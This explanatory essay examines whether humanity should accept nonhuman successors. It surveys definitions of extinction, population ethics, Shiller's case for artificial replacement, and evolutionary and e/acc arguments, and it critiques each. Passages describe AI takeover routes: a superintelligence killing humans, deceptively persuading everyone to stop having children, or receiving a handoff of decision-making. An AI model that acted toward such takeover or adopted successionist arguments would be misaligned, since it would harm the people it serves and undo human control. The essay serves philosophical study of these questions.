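# Should humanity choose nonhuman successors? The moral value of successor species

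## What it means for humanity to have successors

A successor to humanity is a kind of being that takes humanity's place in the future. Some of the successors that philosophers discuss descend from humans. They could be a species that evolves from ours, or people who change their bodies and minds so much that no biologist would class them as *Homo sapiens*. Others are machines that humans build. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) uses the term "existential ethics" for the study of whether human extinction would be good or bad, right or wrong. This field includes the question of whether humanity could rightly make way for such successors or turn itself into them.

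The field is young, according to Torres, because most people in the West long thought human extinction was impossible, so few worked out its ethics. Until the early nineteenth century, most accepted the Great Chain of Being, a picture of nature in which no kind of creature could ever vanish. Most were also Christians, for whom the disappearance of humanity had no place in God's plan.

People outside philosophy now discuss this topic too. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI that humans would want as their replacement. One speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, pleaded for AI to be just a tool. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), successionist ideas have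 gradually gained momentum, and the essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts the rise of ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. People who debate these ideas can mean different things by "extinction" without noticing.

### Narrow and broad extinction

Biologists count a species as extinct when its last member dies. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, applies the same rule to us, so humanity goes extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. This is narrow extinction, and it is probably what most people mean by human extinction.

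Many writers on the long-term future use "humanity" to mean more than *Homo sapiens*. Nick Bostrom, an influential philosopher of risks to humanity's survival, defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have". (A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake.) They add that these descendants could belong to a different species or not be biological at all. Broad extinction is therefore the end of *Homo sapiens* and every descendant or successor of comparable moral status. Torres made the same distinction in a Salon article (2023), using "terminal extinction" for the end of our species and "final extinction" for its end without successors.

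Definitions of "humanity" can disagree about whether the same event is human extinction. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task, and it kills everyone on Earth and outlives them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, offers a minimal test: human extinction has occurred if there were instances of "humanity" at one time and there are none at some later time. If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, the machine has caused human extinction. On Bostrom's definition it has not, because the machine is intelligent and originated on Earth, so it is itself an instance of humanity. On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, the answer depends on whether the machine has moral status comparable to ours and whether it counts as our descendant. If both are true, Torres observes, the killing of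 eight billion people is closer to genocide than to omnicide, the killing of everyone.

The broad definitions also differ from one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a blog post, describes a pessimistic scenario in which an AI with no consciousness kills all humans and turns the galaxy into paperclips. On a literal reading of Bostrom's wording, humanity survives as that machine. Under a definition that requires moral status, it does not, at least if a thing without consciousness cannot matter for its own sake. Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster, since his notion of an existential risk also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, would extend "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agent we create, meaning beings who can respond to moral reasons.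 Moral agency is different from moral status, since a baby matters for its own sake long before it can weigh a moral argument.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli describes a problem for anyone who defines "humanity" more broadly. They need a conception of "us" that includes some of our descendants but excludes the AI systems they regard as a danger to us. Finneron-Burns avoids this problem by defining humanity more narrowly, as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, replacement by machines would be the extinction of humanity even if the machines could do everything that humans do. A virus that stripped people of the ability to reason would also cause humanity's extinction, even if every human body survived.

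None of these definitions can settle whether succession would be bad. They decide what the word covers, and a person who adopts Bostrom's usage may still grieve for *Homo sapiens*. What the definitions can do is hide a quarrel. As Torres points out, someone who wants to preserve our species and someone who is working to replace it with a posthuman one can both sincerely endorse the sentence "we should avoid human extinction". (A posthuman is a being that came from humans by enhancement or uploading and differs from them greatly in its capacities.)

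### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

"Extinction" is also ambiguous between the process of dying out and the state that follows it, which Torres calls Going Extinct and Being Extinct. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. One person may fear the pain of dying without dreading being dead, while another dreads both.

Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused our extinction. Both say yes. The first is thinking only of the suffering and of the roughly eight billion lives cut short. The second agrees about the suffering but adds that a vast number of future people would never live, and may think this is by far the worst part. The first replies that nobody can be harmed by never existing.

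The philosopher Derek Parfit sharpened this disagreement in 1984 by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the
difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the 100% war prevents all future generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population of about five billion and lifespans of a hundred years.

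A further loss is anything bad about the state of Being Extinct beyond the harm done in the process of Going Extinct. Some philosophers deny that there is any further loss (Torres calls these equivalence views), some think it is enormous (further-loss views), and some think Being Extinct would be an improvement (pro-extinctionist views).

Parfit's war leaves nobody behind, but with succession a civilisation can continue while *Homo sapiens* is in the state of Being Extinct. The size of the further loss then depends on why Being Extinct is bad. If it is bad because the future is empty, successors with good lives fill that future. If it is bad because there are no more humans, the loss remains however happy the successors are. How humanity went extinct is a separate matter, and a flourishing robot civilisation does not help the people who died in agony to make room for it.

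### Five routes to succession

The slowest route is ordinary evolution. Sauchelli supposes that environmental damage leads our distant descendants to develop heritable traits that make them a new species, although they still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. In this scenario narrow extinction has happened, but it is hard to identify anyone who was harmed. Greaves has written that evolution into a distinct species would not in itself be cause for concern.

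People could also bring about a change of that size deliberately, and much faster. Bostrom argues that enhancement, the use of technology to alter the body or mind, might have very desirable results even if it carried us past the biological boundary of our species, depending on what we changed into. Uploading is the most radical version. In Bostrom's account, a computer emulates the processes of a person's brain, and a successful upload keeps the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It is much less clear whether the person survives. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, which does not move into the computer, so the person dies if the procedure destroys the organism. On the psychological approach, we are minds, and a mind might move into the computer, although some psychological theories rule this out by requiring later mental states to occur in the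 same brain.

Humans might instead stop having children while artificial beings multiply around them. Torres estimates that if everyone stopped, our species would die out in about 120 years. Fertility that stays below replacement level eventually has the same result, and a population can also fall too low to recover. Estimates of the minimum range from 150 to 40,000 people. In an optimistic story on Astral Codex Ten, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make their own art and remember their human forebears fondly, while the humans either stay on Earth or die out.

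In a handoff, humans go on living but AI makes most high-stakes decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that humanity has largely set its own goals throughout history, even when people attributed them to a god, and warns that an ideology in favour of surrendering this ability to AIs could gain support. A handoff is neither narrow nor broad extinction, and it counts as succession only if humanity's "place" in the future means its role as decision-maker. Some writers think this role is what matters. Sauchelli cites a 2025 paper by Cappelen and colleagues that lists loss of autonomy, along with extinction and near-extinction, as a way humanity might fail to survive.

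Last, the successors could kill us. Torres describes a superintelligence that attacks with drones and engineered pathogens while it undermines finance, farming and government. This is the extreme form of takeover, which is succession imposed on humans by force or deception.

| Route | Who survives | Who chooses | Where the successor comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual biological change | Our descendants, though in the end no *Homo sapiens* | Nobody | Descends from humans |
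| Enhancement or uploading | The altered people, if they are still the same people; *Homo sapiens* only if some decline | Those who change themselves, if they are free to refuse | Descends from humans |
| Dying out beside artificial offspring | Everyone lives out a natural life; no humans after the last generation | Those who decide against children | Humans build it |
| Transfer of control | Humans | Those who hand over the decisions, perhaps without everyone's agreement | Humans build it |
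| Killing | No humans | The killers | Humans build it, in the AI case |

Real cases could fit more than one row. Torres imagines a superintelligence with superhuman powers of persuasion that convinces everybody on Earth that having children is wrong. The resulting extinction would be voluntary if it persuaded people with good arguments, but a nonviolent takeover if it tricked them. Telling the two apart requires a test of genuine consent.

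### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether AI should succeed humanity may be asking whether the successors would be good, what would be lost if humanity were gone, or whether anyone would have the right to cause this. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

An Astral Codex Ten post imagines that astronomers detect an alien fleet on its way to Earth, and intercepted messages reveal a plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. The post argues that we should still defeat them if some clever trick made it possible, because they would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. This argument concerns the aliens' actions, so someone could accept it and still think their civilisation is splendid.

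Conversely, every human alive might freely agree to leave the Earth to machines that turn out to have no inner life, and the result would be a world in which nothing matters to anyone. Even if the successors were admirable and everyone agreed, something irreplaceable might end when the last human died. Derek Shiller argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. He infers what humans ought to do from the quality of their successors, and that inference needs its own defence.

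### Welfare and whom it counts for

Comparing a human future with a successor's future requires some terms from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many.

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it. A migraine lowers a person's welfare, and a good friendship usually raises it. A being with moral status, called a moral patient, can be wronged, as a dog is when someone tortures it. A vase is not a moral patient, so smashing it wrongs at most its owner. Whether an AI could be a moral patient is an open question. Greaves and MacAskill think it plausible that conscious machines would have moral status at least comparable to ours, and they argue that the leading theories of mind allow consciousness to arise in digital form. Their argument supports the possibility of conscious machines, but it does not show that the machines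 that actually replaced us would be conscious.

The total view holds that one future is better than another if it contains more total welfare. So twenty billion people with good lives make a better world than ten billion with equally good lives. On this view, the stakes of succession are very large because digital beings could be so numerous. Greaves and MacAskill report estimates by Toby Newberry in which a civilisation that stays on Earth for a million years contains 10<sup>14</sup> future lives without digital minds and 10<sup>18</sup> with them. The digital future would contain ten thousand times as much welfare if the average life went equally well in both, but digital minds that felt nothing would add no welfare.

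A person-affecting view denies that totals matter in this way, holding that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A couple who decide against having a child make no child worse off, because that child never exists. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the longtermism paper describes the attitude as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives", and grants that extinction then looks much less bad. On this view, the absence of later human generations would be worse for nobody. The same is true of the machines, so the prospect of 10<sup>18</sup> happy digital lives gives us no reason to create them for their own sake. Killing people who now exist would still be terrible on this view, because it would be worse for them.

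## The argument that successors with better lives should replace us

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is a short article with a startling conclusion: humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet to artificial beings. Shiller starts from the ordinary thought that we owe something to the people who come after us, and adds some assumptions about technology. In numbered steps, the argument goes like this:

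1. Humans will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the defects that make human lives worse.
3. We should not improve our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who those generations are. (Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle.)
4. No good distinction separates harming future generations from failing to benefit them. So we should also greatly improve their lives where the cost to us is comparatively low, even if our choice changes who they are. (This is the Future Beneficence Principle.)
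5. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that support human lives would do more good supporting artificial ones.
6. Humanity could die out at little cost to the people alive at the time.
7. Therefore, once we can design artificial beings whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should bring about the extinction of the human race and devote the resources to them. (This is the Artificial Replacement Thesis.)

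Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. He counts consciousness, emotion, creativity, friendship and artistic insight among the morally relevant features. He admits that the possibility of conscious machines needs a defence he cannot give in the article. If the premise is true, artificial happiness matters as human happiness does. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that artificial beings who differ from us in no morally relevant respect would deserve similar moral consideration.

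To support premise 2, Shiller points out that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. We age, fall ill and die. We want things we cannot have, act against our own interests and treat outsiders cruelly. A designer could create successors without these flaws.

Shiller claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but he does not say we have an obligation to do it. People may have a right to natural children if they want them, and humanity might do nothing wrong by carrying on. He rules out bringing about extinction by force or suicide, and imagines that each human generation is smaller than the last or that artificial children take the place of human ones.

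### Why harming and failing to benefit seem to merge

Premise 4 depends on what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Which people come to exist depends on who has children with whom and when, so any large policy changes who is born later. Suppose one generation burns all its cheap fuel and leaves a hotter, poorer world. Two centuries later, somebody whose life is hard but worth living complains about this. If the earlier generation had saved the fuel, different couples would have met and conceived at different moments, and the person complaining would never have existed, so this life was the only one they could have had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, it is unclear why it would be wrong to create somebody whose life is unavoidably flawed but worth having, if no one else's interests are at stake.

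Most people still think the fuel policy is wrong, and Shiller agrees. He says it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for economic gain and excuse ourselves because the victims owe us their existence. But if the policy is wrong, the reason cannot be that it makes those people worse off.

Shiller then asks what could make harming future generations worse than failing to benefit them. One candidate is the difference between doing and allowing. Burning the fuel produces a worse life, while refusing to make a sacrifice merely allows one. Shiller finds this distinction suspect because he thinks its appeal comes from the difference between intending a bad result and foreseeing it, and neither of his principles involves anyone's intentions.

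Another candidate is the difference between lowering people's welfare and not raising it. Suppose that under one policy Anna will exist with welfare 50, and under another Ben will exist instead with welfare 90. Choosing the first policy does not lower Anna's welfare, because she could never have had more, and it takes nothing from Ben, who never exists. When our choice determines who will exist, there is nobody whose welfare we could raise or lower. A rule against lowering future welfare can then only mean "do not choose the lower level when a higher one is available", which is the same rule as "choose the higher level".

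A critic could try to measure harm against the path that history is already taking. We would then have a duty not to make the future worse than it would be on that path, but no duty to make it better. Shiller replies that there may be no such path when the future depends so heavily on the choice we are now making.

Shiller has a second argument for premise 4. Almost every policy with large effects on the far future has some good effects and some bad ones. If only the harms counted, hardly anything we did would be permissible, so the benefits must carry some moral weight. This argument proves less than he needs, because benefits might offset harms without giving us a reason to act when there are no harms to offset. Someone could accept that the joys of future people offset their sorrows and still deny that we should make sacrifices so that more joyful people exist.

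We can also condemn the fuel policy without accepting premise 4. Perhaps we owe a decent life to anyone we cause to exist, and the policy is wrong because the people in the hot world fall below that standard. Choosing Anna over Ben then wrongs nobody, provided that a life at 50 is decent. But this view gives up premise 3 in its general form, since it doesn't imply that a generation acts wrongly if it squanders a splendid future and leaves a merely comfortable one.

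### From one child to all later generations

Shiller's principle resembles one in reproductive ethics. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed the principle of procreative beneficence, under which prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one whose life they expect to go best. Suppose a couple has two embryos after fertility treatment, and a test shows that one will probably develop a painful disease in middle age. Under the principle, they should implant the other, even though a child born from the affected embryo could not complain of having missed a healthier life.

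Later versions make clear that the principle applies to couples who have already decided to have a child, and does not cover whether to have children or how many to have. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The Moral Obligation to Create Children with the Best Chance of the Best Life*, say that such couples have "a significant moral reason" to select the child with the highest expected well-being. Bourne, Douglas and Savulescu (2012), in *Procreative beneficence and in vitro gametogenesis*, likewise address couples already planning a child.

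Shiller adds artificial children to the list of candidates. If an artificial child would have a better life than any biological one, the principle seems to favour the artificial child, and he thinks it makes no moral difference that such a child is made of silicon and created in an unusual way. He says his argument could rely mostly on Savulescu's principle, but he prefers his own because he thinks our reasons for replacement come from all later generations, not just the next one. If we could found a lasting utopia, the advantages would keep accumulating.

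Made-up numbers illustrate the difference in scale. If a couple choose a child with welfare 90 over one with welfare 50, the gain is 40. If artificial people with welfare 90 fill that one place in the population for a hundred generations, instead of humans with welfare 50, the gain is 4,000. The loss to the humans who step aside occurs once, while the gain recurs in every later generation.

### Ten billion humans or fifty billion artificial people

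Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion humans at welfare 50 or 50 billion artificial people at welfare 90, where a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the one living it. Theories of population ethics evaluate the two futures as follows.

| View | 10 billion humans at 50 | 50 billion artificial people at 90 | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 billion | 4,500 billion | Artificial |
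| Average | 50 | 90 | Artificial |
| Critical level of 60 | −100 billion | +1,500 billion | Artificial |
| Person-affecting | Worse for nobody | Worse for nobody | Neither, apart from effects on people who exist anyway |

On the total view, a future's value is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare, so the artificial future is nine times as good. On the average view, the number of people doesn't matter, so even a single artificial person with a welfare of 90 would be better than all 10 billion humans.

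A critical-level view values each life by its welfare minus a fixed level. With the level at 60, each human life counts as minus 10 and each artificial life as plus 30. At that level, an empty planet would be better than one with 10 billion human lives that are well worth living. The human future ranks above the artificial one only if the level is above 100, and then both futures count as bad, with the human one ahead because it contains fewer people.

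Nobody lives in both futures, so on a person-affecting view neither future is worse for anyone in it, and only the transition's effects on people who exist either way matter. If eight billion people are alive and each loses one unit of welfare through replacement, the person-affecting view counts a loss of 8 billion units and no gain, so replacement is bad. The total view counts a net gain of 3,992 billion units.

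Person-affecting views therefore offer a simple way to resist Shiller's argument, but they also imply that nothing is wrong with the fuel policy if everyone it affects owes their existence to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit concluded from such cases that the correct theory of beneficence, which he called Theory X, would not be person-affecting. The alternatives also have problems. Some imply what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

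*Eigenism*, a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), contains an AI version of the repugnant conclusion. It compares a billion humans who live deeply fulfilled lives with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each human life has a value of 90 and each AI life a value of 0.01, the totals are 90 billion and 1,000 billion, so the total view implies that we should choose the AIs. The average view and the critical-level view both favor the humans. Shiller's thesis does not have this consequence, because it applies only when each artificial life is significantly better than a human one. But someone who accepts the total view in order to reach Shiller's conclusion also has to accept choosing the AIs in Hendrycks's case.

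Hendrycks wants to block this argument by multiplying each being's welfare by its connectedness to the community, meaning the share of the community's pattern of history, relationships and projects that the being carries. Beings who carry the same piece of this pattern divide the credit for it, so the shares of a whole population can never add up to more than one. If everyone in a population has the same welfare, the population's value is therefore that welfare times the fraction of the pattern it carries, regardless of its size. In the example above, artificial people at 90 would have more value than humans at 50 if they carried more than five ninths as much of the pattern as future humans would. Hendrycks expects generic AIs to carry almost none of it, so his formula would count against replacing us with them. But it could still favor replacing us with successors who had been taught enough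 of our history, relationships and projects to carry them on.

### The cost to the last humans

Premise 6 is that humanity could die out in relative comfort. Shiller admits that one might imagine the last generation as anguished and lonely, but he sees no reason they must be, because they would have one another and their artificial children for company.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to doubt this. Everyone becomes infertile, so the people now alive are the last. Scheffler expects widespread despair even though nobody dies early, because the point of so much of what we do depends on people who come later. A cancer researcher hopes that somebody will use the cure, and a composer hopes that somebody will listen. If Scheffler is right, the end of the human line could take much of the meaning out of the lives of people who exist now, which is the kind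 of loss Shiller says would be small.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, accepts most of this and argues that artificial beings could take the place of human descendants. In his view, some of the meaning in our lives depends on later beings who think roughly as we do and care about similar projects, whether or not they share our genes. He asks readers to imagine that the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings with hopes like ours, and that a catastrophe will wipe them out thirty days after the reader's death. He expects this to disturb readers about as much as Scheffler's original cases do. That is Danaher's own reaction, and it shows at most that we would mourn such beings, not that we would be content to have no other heirs.

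Danaher's answer also raises a problem for Shiller's argument. Danaher wants artificial offspring whose abilities fall within or slightly beyond the normal human range, because beings who differed drastically from us might stop caring about our projects. Shiller's case is strongest when the successors' lives are far better than ours, but such lives probably wouldn't always be so familiar. Making successors more like us reduces the loss to the last humans, but it may also reduce the benefit of replacing us.

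Danaher wants to make the lives of people who exist now more meaningful. He claims only that this is a reason to create artificial offspring, and that other considerations might outweigh it. He thinks they could be better heirs than biological children in some respects, because they would be sturdier, could travel between the stars without air or water, and would not require anyone to go through pregnancy. But he does not argue for extinction, and he is happy for biological children to continue alongside them.

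Replacement would also be a loss for people who want children of their own. Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, doubts that a machine would be much of a substitute for a child. Many parents want a genetic tie, and a machine that was self-sufficient from its first day might never grow attached to the people who made it.

How much sacrifice is too much depends on the word "comparatively" in premise 4. If it means "compared with the benefit", almost any sacrifice will be small enough. In the example, the gain of 4,000 billion units would outweigh a loss of up to 500 units for each of eight billion people, which is ten times the 50 units of welfare in a whole human life. Shiller's remark about relative comfort suggests that he means a sacrifice that is small in itself. That reading makes his principle much more attractive, but the despair Scheffler describes would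 then be enough to defeat the argument.

### The best possible people or good enough ones

Critics of procreative beneficence deny that parents must aim for the best. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, argues that Savulescu confuses reasons with obligations, since even excellent parents usually don't do everything they believe would help their child most. Shiller can partly avoid this objection because he never says that replacement is obligatory. But he still needs the reason for replacement to be strong enough to make ending itself the decent choice for a whole species.

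Balistreri prefers a principle of parental responsibility, which expects parents to try to give any child they have a good life. A child does not need the best life available, and the parents' own interests count too. If human lives at 50 are good enough, we may go on having human children although artificial ones would live at 90. (Balistreri credits the extension of procreative beneficence to machines to Danaher, but Danaher's article does not rely on that principle. Shiller's does.)

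This defence of human children may not last. Balistreri worries that once artificial people outperform humans at everything, humans will lose the most important jobs and social roles, and later generations of humans may no longer have good lives. Parental responsibility could then also favour artificial children. He considers human reserves on Earth or settlements on other planets without intelligent machines, but thinks humans there might lose the benefits of technological progress. In this scenario, however, the artificial people make human lives worse, so someone who foresaw it would have a reason not to build them.

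Another doubt concerns the value of adding people, since many philosophers think there is no duty to create happy beings. Shiller's argument depends only partly on such a duty. In the example, 400 billion of the 4,000 billion gain comes from replacing 10 billion people at 50 with 10 billion at 90. Counting this as a gain requires only the claim that if some population will exist anyway, it is better for it to be well off. The other 3,600 billion, nine tenths of the gain, comes from 40 billion additional people, and anyone who sees no value in adding happy people would not count it.

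The same numbers show a problem with premise 5. Shiller argues that humans use resources badly, since each of us needs food and living space, and farming already takes up a large part of the Earth's surface. Suppose we set aside one per cent of the resources for humans. That share would support 100 million humans at 50, and the rest would support 49.5 billion artificial people at 90, giving a total of 4,460 billion. Full replacement gives 4,500 billion, so keeping humanity alive would reduce the total value by less than one per cent. Shiller himself would allow a token human population if variety required it. Even on the total view, then, the argument supports giving artificial people most of the resources far more strongly than it supports letting the last humans disappear.

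### Whether imperfection makes lives better

Shiller's opponents could also question whether the artificial lives would be so good. People value difficult achievements, and an achievement is difficult only for someone who might fail. A being that got everything it wanted might be happy but still have an empty life. Our weaknesses could give human lives a depth that perfect beings would lack.

Shiller grants that obstacles improve lives, but replies that we could give artificial people imperfections too. We could make them mortal, or give them gambling problems or neurotic insecurities that mostly defeat their search for love. The objection succeeds only if human lives are already close to the best mixture of hardship and ease, or if we would be worse at putting useful hardships into artificial lives. Shiller finds both ideas dubious. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had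 given us just the right amount of misery and just the right lifespan, and we do not act as though it had. People do not feel lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents do not teach their children to manage money badly so that solvency will mean more to them later.

The reply works well against the claim that our actual flaws are ideal, but less well when it comes to designing hardship for others. A woman who overcomes a gambling problem has overcome something nobody chose for her. An artificial person who learned that engineers had given her the problem to build her character might reasonably resent it, and might feel that her victory was not really her own. Shiller could answer that engineers might leave some hardships to chance, as nature does, but they would still have decided how much suffering to allow.

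Eric Dietrich's *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) makes a similar but harsher case for extinction. Dietrich focuses less on how well human lives go than on what humans do to others. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species will be extinct within a century if we keep destroying the biosphere at the current rate, and he compares humanity to an asteroid. He argues that we also treat one another badly and traces much of this to evolution, with child abuse and rape as his main examples. He reports that having a stepfather is the best predictor that a child will suffer abuse, and he links this to langur monkeys, among which new dominant males kill their predecessors' infants. He therefore doubts that education could cure us without draconian measures.

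Dietrich thinks that art and science once justified our continued existence, but that the prospect of AI has changed this. He argues that we should build machines, which he calls "Homo sapiens 2.0", that keep the best of humanity without its vices, and then go extinct.

Making humans happier might answer Shiller's argument but not Dietrich's, because happy people can still be cruel. But Dietrich infers that human cruelty is permanent from its evolutionary origin, which is doubtful because better laws and upbringing can make an evolved tendency rarer. A smaller or more careful human population could also spare other species without dying out. Dietrich asserts that human depravity outweighs human goodness, but he gives no method for weighing them.

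The objection Dietrich takes most seriously is that his machines might feel no wonder, and so produce no art and no profound science. They would be given a scientific picture of the world without having passed through myth and mystery to reach it, and would never have believed that the sun was a god. Dietrich answers that science is wearing away our own sense of mystery too. He also expects the machines to run into the problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness seems impossible to explain, and thinks these are hard enough to amaze anyone.

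### Designing good people

Shiller and Dietrich assume the makers will choose their successors' characters. Balistreri thinks this would wrong the successors. In his view, if a machine is a person, it would be wrong to program it to enjoy serving us, even if it would be happy, because we would irreversibly take away its chance to choose its own life. He also objects to programming in moral principles and goals. Parents may teach a child their values because the child can later question and reject them, and he thinks we should raise artificial people in the same way. They could begin with limited abilities and move into more adult bodies as they learn.

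An artificial person who is free to reject our values might conclude that the world would be better without humans. Balistreri concludes that we should not make artificial people if we cannot hope to shape their values through education.

Balistreri's line between programming and education is hard to draw. Every mind has to start with some dispositions, and a child who is inclined to be kind did not choose that either. A maker who refuses to select an artificial person's temperament leaves it to chance, which respects the person's autonomy no more than selecting it would. Even so, Balistreri's argument exposes a tension in premise 2. For a successor's good character to be more its own, the makers must leave it more freedom, and they are then less able to promise that it will be wise, kind and happy.

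### Running the argument backwards

Shiller knows that many readers will find his conclusion harder to believe than any of his premises. He says they may treat the argument as a reductio, a proof that at least one premise is false because together they imply something unacceptable. This reading is more tempting given a footnote in which he calls a stronger thesis about as plausible as the original, namely that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures too. Anyone who rejects the conclusion still has to say which premise is false, and Shiller suggests three places to disagree.

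A sceptic can deny that we could create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. Shiller calls this very reasonable, especially the doubt about whether we could know. But it doesn't answer the moral question, and a better science of the mind could remove this excuse for avoiding it.

The sceptic can also say that humans have some value that nothing could replace, but Shiller cannot see what it would be. Artificial beings could not, by definition, share our origin in undirected natural forces, but he thinks it ad hoc to treat this naturalness as a chief virtue.

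The remaining way to reject the argument is to hold that we owe future generations very little, which Shiller calls an extreme view with few adherents. But a sceptic can take a more moderate view, believing that we owe decent lives to the people we bring into existence, and that ruining the climate would wrong them, while denying that we must let whoever could be happiest replace us.

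## Arguments from evolution and inevitability

Shiller defends replacement by comparing how well humans and artificial people would live. Other writers, many of them scientists and engineers, argue from the history of life. Some see humanity as one stage in the growth of intelligence, some think machines will take over whatever we do, and some call the machines our children. The same person often makes all three arguments, but each fails for a different reason.

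### Humanity as a stage in the growth of intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that culture is becoming independent of biology. He wrote that humans rely on a vast body of information stored outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. People still have to keep this culture going, but machines do more of the work every year. Moravec predicted that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he expected robots to have the processing power of a reptile's brain after 2000 and of a human brain in the 2030s.

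The cosmologist Martin Rees holds a similar view. According to *Martin Rees*, Dan Faggella's introduction to their interview, Rees thinks humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds designed by other artificial minds. He thinks wasting the chance of a far more varied future would be a greater tragedy than losing our species.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022 to speed up technology, above all AI. In a statement of principles quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he appeals to thermodynamics, citing the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. Verdon infers that futures in which matter has captured more usable energy and turned it into entropy are exponentially more likely. E/acc aims to help this process along, and according to Vox, Verdon has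 written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

These views share an argument:

1. The universe has produced more and more complex and intelligent things.
2. Machines can carry this growth further than humans can.
3. We should help the growth continue, even at humanity's expense.
4. Therefore, humanity should make way for machines.

Premises 1 and 2 describe what has happened and what could happen. Only premise 3 is about what anyone should do, and no physics or biology supports it. A forest fire turns usable energy into entropy very quickly, and nobody thinks this is a reason to start one. Verdon could reply that he means long-run growth, and a burnt forest captures little energy afterwards. But by that standard, the unconscious paperclip machine in the Astral Codex Ten scenario, which would capture the energy of a whole galaxy, would serve his purpose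 as well as any civilisation.

Rees's position avoids this problem if the title of Faggella's episode describes it correctly. On that description, he thinks we should step aside if the machines are conscious. This condition comes from a view about what makes a future worth having, not from evolution, so Rees needs the sort of defence that Shiller tries to give.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and reward, says in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and that life is now giving rise to designed beings. In his account, living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand the minds they build and can change them. That description fits existing AI poorly, because developers train neural networks made up of enormous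 sets of numbers that nobody can interpret, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In that respect, developers are more like parents than designers.

Sutton also thinks creating intelligent machines is part of humanity's role in the universe, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns “against centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. But a role in this sense requires someone to assign it, or at least a purpose for it to serve. We may well cause such machines to exist, as stars caused planets to exist, without that being our purpose.

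### Whether success in selection shows value

A trait that helps its carriers leave more descendants can spread even if it makes them miserable or cruel, as Shiller and Dietrich noted. This counts against a defender of premise 3 who might say that winning an evolutionary contest is itself a sign of merit. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gives a good counterexample in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), although he uses it to explain why lives are short. The Mediterranean octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves, but if a certain gland is removed, it goes on eating and lives twice as long.

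Our own success is no better as evidence of moral value. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and *Keep the Future Human* notes in its last chapter, *The choice before us*, that our ancestors were at least partly responsible. Our ancestors were better at surviving in ice-age Europe, but that doesn't show that their lives were more valuable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Charles Rubin adds that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges a species to commit suicide. He argues that if humans have evolved the ability to guide evolution, they might as well use it to survive. He also asks why intelligence should be the only quality that counts, when it is one of many that people value in each other.

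Rubin's other objection is less convincing. He doubts that our distant ancestor, a large-eyed lemur, could have pictured a good human life, and he argues that we are just as poorly placed to call a world of machines better than ours. If so, we cannot call it worse either. The lemur's ignorance did not make human lives bad, and ours is only a reason for caution.

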